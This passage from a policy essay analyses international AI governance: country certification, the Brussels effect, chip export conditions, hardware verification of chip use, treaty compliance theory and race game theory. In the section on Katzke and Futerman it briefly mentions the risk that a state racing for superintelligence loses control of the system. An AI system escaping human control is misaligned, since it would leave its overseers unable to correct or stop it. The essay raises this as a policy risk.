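The most ambitious kind of registry would list governments. Trager and co-authors, two of whom worked at Microsoft, proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. To earn a certificate, a country would have to adopt agreed minimum rules for civilian frontier AI and show that it could enforce them. One version would require licences for models trained with more than 10²⁴ calculations, for the companies that train them, and for data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips.

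Members would refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to sell those countries chips and other inputs. The organisation itself would have no power to punish anyone.

Aviation already works roughly like this. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how each government oversees its airlines and publishes the results. If the American regulator finds that a country falls short of ICAO's standards, it can stop that country's airlines from flying to the United States. In shipping, ports can detain or turn away vessels from countries that fail to meet international standards. Trager and colleagues cite a fall in civil aviation accidents, from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, despite an enormous increase in passengers. Aircraft also became much better in that time, so the figures don't show how much of the fall came from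 the audits.

A country with no frontier developers would have good reasons to join. It would have few companies to regulate, the organisation could monitor those for it at lower cost, and joining would let it keep access to chips and foreign markets. Developers in certified countries would gain some protection from rivals in countries with laxer rules, though they would also press for easy standards.

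China and the United States have much less reason to join. Chatham House, a British think tank, argues that China cannot accept outside access to confidential model weights and training methods. The proposal partly addresses this objection, because each country's own regulator would inspect its companies and the international body would only assess the regulator. But the body would still need enough information to detect when a regulator was protecting a favored domestic company. According to the proposal, some standards may also depend on technical knowledge that leading countries will refuse to share.

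According to Chatham House, the United States has no incentive to constrain its companies by treaty when it can regulate them at home. The threat of exclusion is also weakest against the country whose products everyone wants. When American regulators bar a small country's airlines, American passengers lose a few routes, but if the United States stayed out of the AI agreement, members would have to give up American models. A member that valued those models more than the extra pressure on Washington would keep buying them. Import bans work best against countries whose products the members can do without, and those countries rarely pose the greatest AI risk.

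Trager and colleagues suggest making the bans more reliable by requiring every member to write them into its own law as a condition of certification. Consider a group with one large market, worth 6 to each of its trading partners, and four small ones, worth 1 each. A certificate is worth 9 to a small member because it gives access to the large market and the other three small ones. Suppose the safety duties cost that member 3 and the bans cost it 2. If the bans are optional, it can skip them and save 2. If skipping them means losing its certificate, it would lose 9 and save only 5, even if it dropped the safety duties too, so it complies with both.

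The same condition makes the agreement fragile. If the large market leaves, a certificate gives access only to the other three small markets. It is then worth 3 and still costs 5, so the small members leave too. They would also have a second reason to leave, because staying would require them to stop buying AI from the large market. The agreement's designers warned that the departure of a few key markets could set off such a cascade.

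Customs officers would also find the bans difficult to apply. An inspector can see which airline owns a plane, but not whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a car's brakes. Downloaded models don't pass through customs at all. Banning the direct sale of uncertified AI services would be more practical, but it would exert less pressure.

Trade law is probably not the main obstacle. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules let governments restrict trade to protect life, health or essential security, if the restriction isn't disguised protectionism. The proposal's legal appendix argues that bans based on an agreed international standard would probably pass. But the WTO also asks whether a less restrictive measure would achieve the same goal. An exporter whose product had passed a rigorous safety test could fairly question a ban based on its government's lack of a certificate.

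Military systems would remain outside the agreement. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that exemptions for defence and national security, like the one in the EU's AI Act, recur across the jurisdictions it covers. A country with well-regulated companies could therefore be certified while running a dangerous military programme.

Researchers still cite the proposal, for example in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), but no government has set up the organisation. Later ideas are more modest. The United Nations University's March 2026 article *The AI Governance Arbitrage* treats a single global regulator as unlikely and suggests that governments recognise one another's core safety standards. To enter a market, developers would need a "governance passport", an auditable record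 of how they had trained, tested and monitored a model. A careful developer could then sell abroad even if its own government did nothing, so the passport would put less pressure on that government to act.

### Do a large market's rules spread abroad?

An international certificate would be unnecessary if access to one big market were enough to change how developers behave everywhere. This influence is usually called the Brussels effect. Companies sometimes apply EU rules to what they sell elsewhere, as Apple did when it put USB-C charging ports on its phones worldwide, and other governments sometimes copy the rules into their own laws.

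Suppose a developer earns 30 in the EU and 70 elsewhere, and complying with an EU rule costs 5. It has three options.

- It can sell one compliant version everywhere. If the rule makes the product slightly less attractive and loses it 4 in sales outside the EU, it ends up with 91.
- It can keep a separate version for the EU. If that costs an extra 6, it ends up with 89.
- It can leave the EU and earn 70.

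The developer chooses one version, so the rule spreads beyond the EU. If a separate version cost only 2, the developer would make 93 by keeping two, and the rule would apply only in the EU. If compliance cost 35 instead of 5, the developer would do best by leaving the EU. A rule spreads only when complying is cheap enough to be worthwhile and a separate version is expensive.

While the AI Act was still a draft, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) used this reasoning in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* to forecast that both kinds of Brussels effect were likely for parts of the law. They expected companies to follow the high-risk rules abroad for products such as medical devices and some software for managing workers, but less so for credit scoring, where markets are more regional. They thought other governments, especially those that trade heavily with the EU, would copy some of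 the rules. The forecast depended on conditions including strict rules, competent regulators, customers who would keep buying compliant products, and a high cost of keeping separate versions.

By 2025 many observers had come to doubt a Brussels effect for AI. Lancieri and colleagues judged it unlikely in the short to medium term, partly because Meta and Apple had delayed or avoided releasing their latest AI in Europe. Chatham House wrote that the effect "has yet to materialize in AI" and that many governments which might have imitated the EU had turned elsewhere.

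These verdicts are a little early for the high-risk rules, which don't apply even in Europe until December 2027, so companies have had no finished product to take abroad. But the reasons for the delay count against the forecast, which assumed that EU regulators would be competent. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the technical standards that providers need, and had published one of them by October 2026.

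The condition about strict rules has held up better. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, complained that the EU's amendments were "more cosmetic than real" and mainly gained time. Raposo thinks the AI Act demands too much, but if its duties have survived largely intact, they could still change products outside the EU once they apply.

The best evidence for Siegmann and Anderljung's forecast comes from the EU's labels for AI content, though they saw only a modest chance that companies would extend these labels to other regions. Anthropic's text watermark then spread worldwide because, as in the example, a separate version was too expensive. Siegmann and Anderljung had given a different reason, that removing labels might come to look dishonest.

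Evidence that governments copy the EU is harder to interpret. Twenty countries may exempt their armed forces from AI rules because the EU did, or because every defence ministry asks for the same thing. The matching incident definitions in California, New York and Illinois suggest that governments borrow wording from each other when it suits them, but they can do that without pressure from trade.

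A rule is most likely to spread to other countries if it changes something in the product that a developer cannot easily undo for other markets. Registration does not change the product, and a developer can register in the EU without registering elsewhere. So even if the EU's high-risk rules eventually change products around the world, its database will cover only what providers offer in Europe.

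## Do conditions on chip supply keep buyers and sellers compliant?

Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of advanced chips, and only a few companies can supply them. A supplier can refuse to sell, so access to compute is an excludable benefit. A government could in principle make that access depend on almost any duty, including a safety duty that a registry could never support. The rule would hold only if buyers preferred chips with conditions to whatever they could get without conditions, and sellers turned away buyers who didn't comply.

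### Why suppliers can set conditions

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the world's advanced AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and much of their memory comes from Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea. ASML in the Netherlands is the only company that sells the machines that print the finest circuits. Even Huawei, China's leading chip designer, has relied on this supply chain. According to Epoch AI, a teardown of its best chip in 2025, the Ascend 910C, found processors from TSMC and memory from the Korean companies.

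Chips are also easier to count than software. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated that Huawei runs about 113,000 chips at a large site in Inner Mongolia, equivalent to 81,000 of Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that researchers use as a common measure. They measured the rooftop cooling equipment in satellite images, worked out how much power the buildings could use, and compared the result with Huawei's chip sales.

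The 90 per cent range around that estimate runs from 36,000 to 141,000, so an outsider can find a big data centre and judge its rough size, but could not tell whether 10,000 chips had gone missing from it. The outsider also cannot tell from the cooling towers whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

### Four kinds of condition

| Condition | How it works | What it leaves open |
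|---|---|---|
| Export licence | A government approves a sale before the chips leave | What the buyer does with them later |
| Customer check | A cloud provider finds out who is renting its chips and who owns that customer | What the customer runs on them |
| Location check | A chip proves that it is close to a known server | Who is using the chip, and for what |
| Hardware guarantee | A secure processor proves how the chip has run, or blocks some uses | Chips made without the processor |

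In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues the licences. Under its May 2026 guidance, a company with a Chinese headquarters or ultimate parent needs a licence for advanced chips wherever the company is located (BIS 2026). Cloud providers matter because a customer can use a chip without owning it. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the government needs customer checks even to enforce its existing rules, because it cannot otherwise know how China uses rented compute.

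A location check can work by timing a signal. If a chip's reply reaches a server 10 milliseconds after the server's request, the chip can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away, because nothing travels faster than light. A chip could be set to lock unless it passes this test regularly.

Any of these could support a duty, but only if the buyer can get the chips by carrying it out. A flat ban gives a buyer no reason to behave well. For three years American policy towards China was close to a ban, because officials refused applications for advanced chips by default. That changed in January 2026 for chips like Nvidia's H200, a more powerful relative of the H100. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, officials now review applications case by case if the exporter meets certain conditions. These include enough supply for American buyers,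 testing by an independent American laboratory, customer checks and safeguards on remote access. None of them requires a buyer to test its AI models for dangerous abilities.

### When does a buyer stop complying?

A hypothetical Chinese developer has a business worth 10 with American chips and 3 with Chinese ones, so its burden limit, the most it will bear to keep the American supply, is 7. The supplier asks for three duties: customer checks that cost the developer 1, independent safety tests that cost 2, and a cap on training-run size that costs 3. The developer agrees because the total, 6, is below its limit.

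If Chinese chips improved enough for the developer to earn more than 4 with them, it would leave rather than accept all three duties. The supplier could keep it by dropping the cap on training, but only until the alternative was worth more than 7. Above 7, the supplier would have to drop the safety tests too, and above 9 the developer would leave even if only the customer checks remained. The training cap would be dropped first because it is the heaviest duty, though it may be the one that matters most for safety.

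The developer might also be able to get American chips without a licence. If it expected to earn 6 that way, after allowing for the risk of losing the chips, its limit would be 4 however poor Huawei's chips were. Better enforcement against unlicensed supply therefore lets a supplier ask more of its licensed buyers.

Past sales also matter because a supplier can usually withhold only future chips. If a developer already owns enough chips to earn 6, its limit is 4 until those chips become outdated.

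The buyer also has to believe that complying will preserve its chip supply. If it sees an even chance that the supplier will cut it off anyway, complying is worth 6.5 on average before the burden of the duties (half of 10 plus half of 3). The heaviest burden it would accept then drops from 7 to 3.5. Chinese buyers have reason to doubt American supply, since the United States relaxed its rules in January 2026 and tightened other parts of them in November.

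### China's alternatives to American chips

The alternatives are still poor in total computing power. Cottier and Bye found that Huawei's Horinger site has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They searched China's main data-centre regions and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will grow to the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028, about an eighth of Colossus 2's current capacity.

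Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are much more powerful, so Huawei's output would provide less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia's. The main shortage is of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor quickly enough to keep it busy.

The gap is narrower for some kinds of work. Epoch AI assumes prices of about $20,000 for Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950DT, and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, the B300 does about 3.4 times as many calculations per dollar, but the two chips move data to and from memory at the same rate per dollar. Moving data is often the bottleneck when a trained model generates answers, so a Chinese company with enough of these Huawei chips might run models quite cheaply while struggling to train them.

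DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, already runs its V4.1 Flash model on Ascend 950 chips for a substantial part of its customer traffic, as TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reported. This shows that the chips work at commercial scale, but not that DeepSeek could train its next frontier model on them. In *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and expects developers to prefer Western chips for training when they can get them. Developers can train on Chinese chips, but at a higher cost.

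Moonshot, another Chinese developer, usually releases a major model every six months. People familiar with the company said it expected this to stretch to 12 months or more if it lost all its overseas compute, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A third developer, Z.AI, may have to delay its next flagship model until 2027, partly because of the new chip rules and partly because American companies have become better at preventing distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one.

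If the sources are right, Moonshot's estimate shows roughly how much delay it should accept to keep its overseas compute. A safety review that added three months to each release would give Moonshot a new model every nine months. Without the compute it would release one every 12 months, so it should accept the review. A review that added seven months would be too much. But Moonshot can't keep its access under the new American rule by testing more carefully, because the rule depends on where a customer has its headquarters.

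### What keeps the sellers together?

A seller that refuses a customer loses money, and the refusal achieves little if somebody else makes the sale. Suppose two countries could each supply all the chips a foreign buyer wants. The sales are worth 6, which the countries split if both sell. Each country also values denying the buyer chips at 4, but gets that benefit only if both refuse to sell.

If both countries hold back their chips, each gets 4. If only one sells, it gets 6 and the other gets 0. If both sell, each gets 3. Each country does better by selling, whatever the other does, so they are in a prisoner's dilemma. If they feared the buyer more, and valued keeping the chips from the buyer at 8, they would be in an assurance game, because each would get 8 if both held back and only 6 by selling alone.

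Companies have less reason than countries to restrict chip sales, because the company alone loses the sale while the whole population shares the security benefit. Nvidia has spent years lobbying to sell more chips to China, according to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026). Nvidia follows the licensing rules because they are law, so sellers' compliance also starts with ordinary law enforcement within one country.

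Between countries, the coalition holds largely because the United States can put pressure on the other suppliers. American export rules cover many chips made abroad with American technology, and the November rule kept their worldwide scope. Samsung and SK Hynix used to have standing approval to receive chipmaking tools that the United States controls, but now need a licence every year, according to *BIS Export Policy Shift* by Introl, a data-centre contractor. Introl presents this as a source of uncertainty for the two companies, but it also gives Washington a yearly chance to withhold tools they need. If the tools are worth 9 to a chipmaker and forbidden sales are worth 4, it will give up the sales to keep the tools.

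This pressure has limits. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system. The rule was meant to give buyers and countries access to the most advanced American models and large clusters of chips if they accepted safety and security measures, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. A safety agreement would need this kind of link between access and compliance. Approved data-centre operators would have had to meet basic security obligations from January 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025).

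In May 2025, amid protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule containing those obligations. It formally rescinded most of the rule in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The sellers' side therefore ended the most ambitious attempt to exchange chip access for obligations before anyone could learn whether buyers would comply.

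New sellers would weaken the coalition further. TechNode also reported that Huawei's cloud business began offering Ascend 950 computing outside China in December 2026. Huawei has too few chips to replace Nvidia for many customers yet. But a country that disliked America's conditions would have another supplier, and China would have no reason to impose the same conditions.

### The November rule on rented chips

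Until recently, American export controls covered shipments of chips better than access to them over the internet. A Chinese developer could rent Nvidia chips in another country's data centre without importing any, although lawyers disagree about whether earlier rules already restricted this. On 15 November, BIS (2026) announced a rule that it said was meant to stop such arrangements from getting around the export limits, and the rule took effect four days later.

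A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold for "significant" is about 760 H100s, or less than 1 per cent of the capacity at Horinger. Linked data centres count together, so an operator can't stay under the threshold by splitting the work between two connected buildings. The rule also applies if an operator takes on such customers after buying the chips.

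The rule gives operators that already served Chinese companies above the threshold 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS also added licence requirements for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, but exempted companies with an American parent. It will accept comments until 19 January 2027, so details such as the threshold could still change.

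The threat to cut off future chips gives data-centre operators a reason to check their customers. If an operator's future supply of chips is worth five times what it earns from Chinese developers, it should turn those developers away whenever it thinks the chance of discovery is above 20 per cent. A fairly low chance of discovery is enough because the operator depends on Nvidia for its whole business. The Chinese developers have less to lose, since the United States already denies many of them direct supply.

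Operators still bear a loss. The Business Times reported that Asian data centres were approaching American clients to replace Chinese demand. An index of B300 rental prices fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in November, though other things also affect that price. If replacement customers are scarce, the governments that host these data centres will have more reason to object.

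### How many chips reach China anyway?

Estimates of diversion vary with what people count. Grunewald concluded that smuggled and remotely accessed chips probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found a gap of about $3 billion between two countries' customs records for 2024 and 2025. Mismatched records can have innocent explanations, so this is weaker evidence than a seizure. Nvidia calls smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*.

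These claims conflict less than they appear to, because Nvidia makes so much more than Huawei that an amount trivial to Nvidia can be large for China. If 4 per cent of Nvidia's 2026 output reached China, the country would gain as much computing power as Huawei makes all year. Grunewald's figure also includes rented chips, which the November rule may reduce.

If the figure is roughly right, unlicensed access has been as important to China as almost everything else it has. It has also reduced what the US government could ask for in return for licences, because a developer that can rent the chips without conditions has little reason to accept any. According to Introl, the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill on remote access, so support for closing that gap extends well beyond the administration.

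### Hardware that proves how a chip is used

Licences and customer checks don't reveal what a chip is doing. In *Part III* of a series on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose adding a small security processor to each advanced AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant case. The processor could prove to outsiders how the chip had run without giving them free access to everything on it. For instance, a developer could show that it hadn't trained any model above an agreed size.

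Countries could use this in two ways. Under a verification agreement, the hardware would only provide proof, and governments would have to respond if a country broke the rules or refused to provide that proof. Under a ruleset agreement, the chip would block forbidden work, such as training a very large model that had not passed safety checks. Changing the rules would require digital signatures from all or most members.

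The United States and China would both have to trust the processor, and neither is likely to trust one the other designed alone. Aarne and Petrie suggest a joint design, or two processors, one from each country, with the chip locking if their outputs differ. An international body would watch production, keep a registry of factories, chips and data centres, and inspect a random sample of finished devices. If it took apart one device in 1,000, it would have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one compromised device if there were 1,000 of them (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), but only about a 10 per cent chance if there were 100. Millions of older chips without the processor would also remain in use.

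A government might still break the agreement to win a race for more powerful AI. Aarne and Petrie model this as a game between two rival powers and give continued cooperation a value of 1. Winning the race is worth *w*, while losing it or a catastrophe is worth 0. If one side breaks the agreement, the other does too once it finds out, and the race resumes. The race ends in catastrophe for both with probability *d*. Otherwise, the side that broke the agreement first wins with probability *p*. The expected value of breaking the agreement is therefore *w*(1 − *d*)*p*, and the agreement is stable if that is less than 1.

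| Value of winning (*w*) | Chance of catastrophe (*d*) | The agreement is stable if *p* is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| 1.5 | 5% | 70% |
| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% |

Aarne and Petrie treat the first row as a reasonable case. With fast detection, breaking the agreement would bring only a small head start, so *p* would stay near 50 per cent between equal rivals. But the third row allows very little delay in detection. A government that values winning twice as much as cooperation and doubts the danger might cheat for a lead of a few months.

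When the condition holds, this is an assurance game in which the hardware provides the assurance. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect verification to be more stable than a ruleset, even though a ruleset sounds stricter. If one side secretly got around the rules built into its chips, the other side's chips would still be restricted, so the cheater would gain a longer lead. Under a verification agreement, the other side could respond at once. The drawback is that both sides would have large numbers of unrestricted chips ready for a sudden race.

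The model probably makes cooperation look too easy. Its authors concede that a government would rather lose to a rival than suffer a catastrophe that destroys both. If losing is worth 0.3 instead of 0, the limit on *p* in the first row falls from 74 to about 68 per cent. The side that is ahead may also refuse to join. With an 80 per cent chance of winning and *w* at 1.5, it would join only if it estimated the chance of catastrophe at more than about 17 per cent. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the weaker side could offer concessions to make joining more attractive.

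Selling chips with these processors could also give a supplier more leverage. If a chip needed a new digital licence every few months, the supplier could disable old chips as well as withhold new ones. A developer whose existing chips would otherwise still be worth 6 might then have only its Chinese alternative, worth 3. But the supplier could use the same power in a trade dispute. A buyer that foresaw this would value the chips less and have another reason to invest in Huawei's.

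### How long can the leverage last?

Conditions on chip supply are sanctions, and they work as long as the supplier is willing to withhold something the buyer can't get elsewhere. They are not self-enforcing the way radio rules are, because a chip works just as well for a developer that ignores the conditions as for one that follows them.

For training large models, the leverage from chip supply could last several more years. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. If Huawei can use only Chinese-made memory, its total output might remain at about 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. For running finished models, the leverage may end sooner. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's chips and software by 2028, or even 2027.

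Withholding chips helps to bring that date forward. Shan and Patel explain that DeepSeek can't buy all the compute it needs and Huawei lacks a frontier developer to show that its chips work, so each has reason to help the other. But selling freely also has drawbacks. The Council on Foreign Relations paper *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s sold to China in 2026 would provide more computing power than the country could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. Once delivered, ordinary chips would keep working even if the buyer broke its promises.

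A supplier that wants buyers to accept safety duties in return for chips therefore has to ask while it is still ahead, and release the chips gradually. No government has yet made that offer to China's frontier developers. Even if one did, buyers would keep to the duties after the supplier lost its lead only if both sides had come to see a race as too dangerous to restart, as they do in the stable cases of Aarne and Petrie's model.

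## Why might the heaviest safety duties not enforce themselves?

Using a common test format makes a developer's own work easier, but heavier duties hurt the developer that obeys them. If it delays a release, rivals may win customers and keep them for good. If it limits a training run, it ends up with a weaker model than it could have built. If it needs outside approval, someone who loses nothing from a delay can block its product.

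Security is expensive, and much of its benefit goes to people other than the developer who pays for it. Suppose better security would cost a developer $8 million and prevent thefts that would cost the developer $3 million and everyone else $30 million. The spending would be worthwhile for society as a whole, but the developer would be $5 million better off without it.

A party can usually gain by breaking one of the heaviest safety duties on its own, so these duties don't enforce themselves the way radio frequency assignments do, where a broadcaster that leaves its frequency risks interference with its own signal. The exception would be a duty that protects the party itself from something terrible. Much of the debate about an AI race concerns whether restraint is such a duty.

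### Treaties that ask for little

States comply with most treaties and rarely punish one another. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argued in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* that this is because states mostly sign treaties that require only modest changes, so cheating would gain them little even if it went unpunished.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom measure a treaty's depth of cooperation by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. If a developer would have spent two months testing a model anyway, a rule that requires two months has a depth of zero, and a rule that requires five months has a depth of three months. Even if every developer complied with the two-month rule, that would not be evidence that they would comply with the five-month one.

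Downs and colleagues compared the problem to judging school orchestras by their wrong notes. In their example, one district cuts rehearsals by 75 per cent, and its orchestras make no more mistakes than those in a district that made no cut. A school board member decides that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestras that rehearse less may have chosen easier music.

Several Cold War arms treaties required little restraint. The 1972 interim agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of intercontinental missile launchers when the United States was building none. SALT II, which followed it, allowed 50 to 70 per cent more nuclear weapons.

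Downs and colleagues also modelled two countries that would each charge tariffs of 100 per cent without an agreement. The threat of two rounds of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5 per cent cut. Deeper cuts make cheating more tempting, so they require a threat of longer retaliation. Even a threat to retaliate for ever cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

Some treaties fit the theory less well. The strategic arms reduction agreement at the end of the Cold War cut the warheads it covered by about 40 per cent but had no provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues replied that the Soviet system had since disappeared, so its earlier behaviour was a poor guide to what would have happened without the treaty. Their reply is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because nobody can observe what states would otherwise have done.

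### Do states cheat or make mistakes?

Downs and colleagues were answering scholars who thought enforcement hardly mattered. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On compliance*, argued that treaty breaches are very often not calculated to gain an advantage. They blamed vague wording, governments' limited capacity to carry out their promises, and the time social and economic changes take. If they were right, treaties need clearer rules, technical help and ways to settle disputes more than they need penalties.

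Penalties alone would not have fixed some problems with AI duties, such as the unclear definition of an incident or Anthropic's slow detection of the false police tip. Companies are less likely to be honestly confused about a release date, though one might still argue that a preview for a few hundred customers is not a release.

Downs (1998) pointed out in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* that negotiators often leave a clause vague because they could not agree, and that a state can later use the vagueness as an excuse. Lack of capacity is also partly a choice, because governments decide how much to spend on oversight. Sending money to governments that fall short may even encourage others to fall short.

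The Washington Naval Treaty, which the great powers negotiated after the First World War, suffered from both ambiguous wording and non-compliance. It did not define "naval base", which left room for argument about Japan's island fortifications. But Japan also built a cruiser, the *Atago*, 20 per cent larger than it had announced, a discrepancy that misreading a clause does not explain.

Chayes and Chayes give an example of how little compliance can achieve. Members of the international whaling convention kept fully to their quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high.

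Downs also reported a test of the link between depth and enforcement, covering 50 multilateral environmental agreements that were in force and that the United States had signed. Thirty-five had no enforcement provisions or only non-binding arbitration, ten referred to specific sanctions or other means of enforcement, and five were too vague to classify.

Downs and two colleagues scored each agreement on enforcement and depth, estimating depth from how much members' behaviour had changed since the signing. The scores had a correlation of 0.74, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

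Downs called the depth score crude and advised scepticism. The score also depends on how much behaviour changed, so a demanding treaty that everybody ignored would count as shallow. The correlation between depth and penalties therefore cannot show whether states add penalties to treaties that demand more or whether penalties make states do more. Both explanations give reason to doubt that a heavy duty will be met if there is no penalty for breaking it.

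When governments agreed to deeper cuts in trade barriers, they also strengthened enforcement. Under the system that preceded the World Trade Organization, either party to a dispute could veto the ruling. The change meant that only a unanimous vote could stop a ruling from taking effect.

### Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma?

This matters only if breaking the rule brings an advantage, and many people think it does in AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that arms control around superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks) would be extremely unstable. He thought a country a few months behind might never catch up. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher, quotes this passage to dispute it.

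Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, also treats racing as each party's better choice whatever the others do. The working paper's evidence includes the war in Ukraine, where both sides went from dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years, despite international talks on governing such weapons. But superintelligence could destroy its maker, which is the main reason a state might hold back from building it. The comparison leaves this out, since a drone rarely threatens the side that launches it.

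In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept for the sake of argument that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, since otherwise nobody would need to race for it. They then argue that anything so powerful would endanger the racing state in three ways.

- Rivals would see the project as a threat to their survival and might attack its data centres before it finished. Good security could make an attack more likely, because rivals would be unable to keep up by stealing the research. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) likewise warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war.
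- The state might lose control of the system. Very rapid progress would leave engineers little time to develop methods of control, and competition would draw money and people away from that work.
- Whoever controlled the system could dominate their own country as well as its enemies, so an American victory might end American democracy.

If these dangers are large enough, the race is an assurance game, which Katzke and Futerman call a trust dilemma. In their example, a state's payoff is 10 if both states hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it alone holds back. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the other is more than about 11 per cent likely to hold back too.

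The numbers are only illustrative, and the dangers do not matter equally to everyone who might decide to race. A leader who expected to control the system might see the concentration of power as a benefit.

Katzke and Futerman also describe a case in which a rational state would race. In their example, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of disaster, and that holding back leaves a 20 per cent chance that China will build it. The United States considers China building it as bad as the disaster. An agreement would change the US decision only if it cut the chance of China building superintelligence to below 10 per cent.

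One argument is that verification could provide enough assurance, because a superintelligence project would need huge data centres and would be easy to distinguish from most civilian AI. The claim that it would be easy to distinguish looks weak now, because companies train their most capable models for ordinary customers in the same kind of data centre that a secret project would use.

### How a 1 per cent risk changes the game

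Whether restraint pays depends on how much danger racing adds and on what each outcome is worth. Suppose a state that races alone gains 10 at its rival's expense, and a catastrophe would cost each of them 1,000. If the rival holds back, racing is worth 10 minus 1,000 times the added risk. Restraint therefore pays once racing adds more than 1 per cent to the chance of catastrophe. (The exact figure is 0.99 per cent if the winner collects the 10 only when there is no catastrophe.)

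The table shows one state's average payoffs at two levels of added risk, assuming that the gains cancel out if both states race and that two racers create no more danger than one.

| What happens | Racing adds 0.5% | Racing adds 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 |
| It races, the other holds back | 5 | −20 |
| Both race | −5 | −30 |
| It holds back, the other races | −15 | −40 |

Suppose two rival states are each deciding whether to race to build a dangerous AI system. A state gains 10 if it races alone and loses 10 if only its rival races. If either or both race, the added risk of a catastrophe is the same, and a catastrophe would mean a loss of 1,000 for each state. If the added risk is 0.5 per cent, the expected loss is 5, so each state does better by racing whatever its rival does, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. At 3 per cent, the expected loss is 30 and this becomes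 an assurance game, in which each state does better by doing what its rival does. If the rival holds back, racing would create a danger that outweighs the gain. If the rival races, the danger is there anyway, and joining in avoids the loss of 10. A state should therefore hold back if it thinks its rival is more than one-third likely to hold back. If the added risk were 1.25 per cent, it would need to be more than 80 per cent sure.

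Whether a rule against racing enforces itself depends on how much risk states think a second racer adds. If a state thought that joining a race already under way would add another 2 per cent to the risk, it would stay out even if its rival raced, and the rule would hold even if the states did not trust each other.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives a general formula for when the game changes. The threshold is a 10 per cent risk if a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad. Hunter Ash, whom the post criticises, had argued that deterrence would not work unless the chance of doom was well above 50 per cent. By the formula, even a 50 per cent threshold requires someone who values victory as highly as they fear the catastrophe. Some decision-makers may come close to that because, as one commenter pointed out, a leader might hope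 superintelligence would save them from ageing.

The loss also has to fall on whoever is racing. Suppose an accident would cost outsiders 1,000 but the developer only 50, because the developer can lose no more than the whole company. The developer will then race until the added risk reaches 20 per cent. A break-in at another company is this type of harm. Self-interest may therefore restrain a state that fears extinction but do little to stop a company from causing smaller disasters.

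Two states that disagree about the risk of racing can face different incentives. Suppose A thinks racing adds a 0.5 per cent risk and B thinks it adds 3 per cent. A will race whatever B does. B would hold back if A did, but it can see that A won't, and it expects to lose 30 by racing and 40 by holding back. So both race, even though B thinks the race is very dangerous. The states may also not know each other's estimates. A state that privately fears the race might play down the danger to get better terms, and one that doesn't might claim to be alarmed to make its rival stop.

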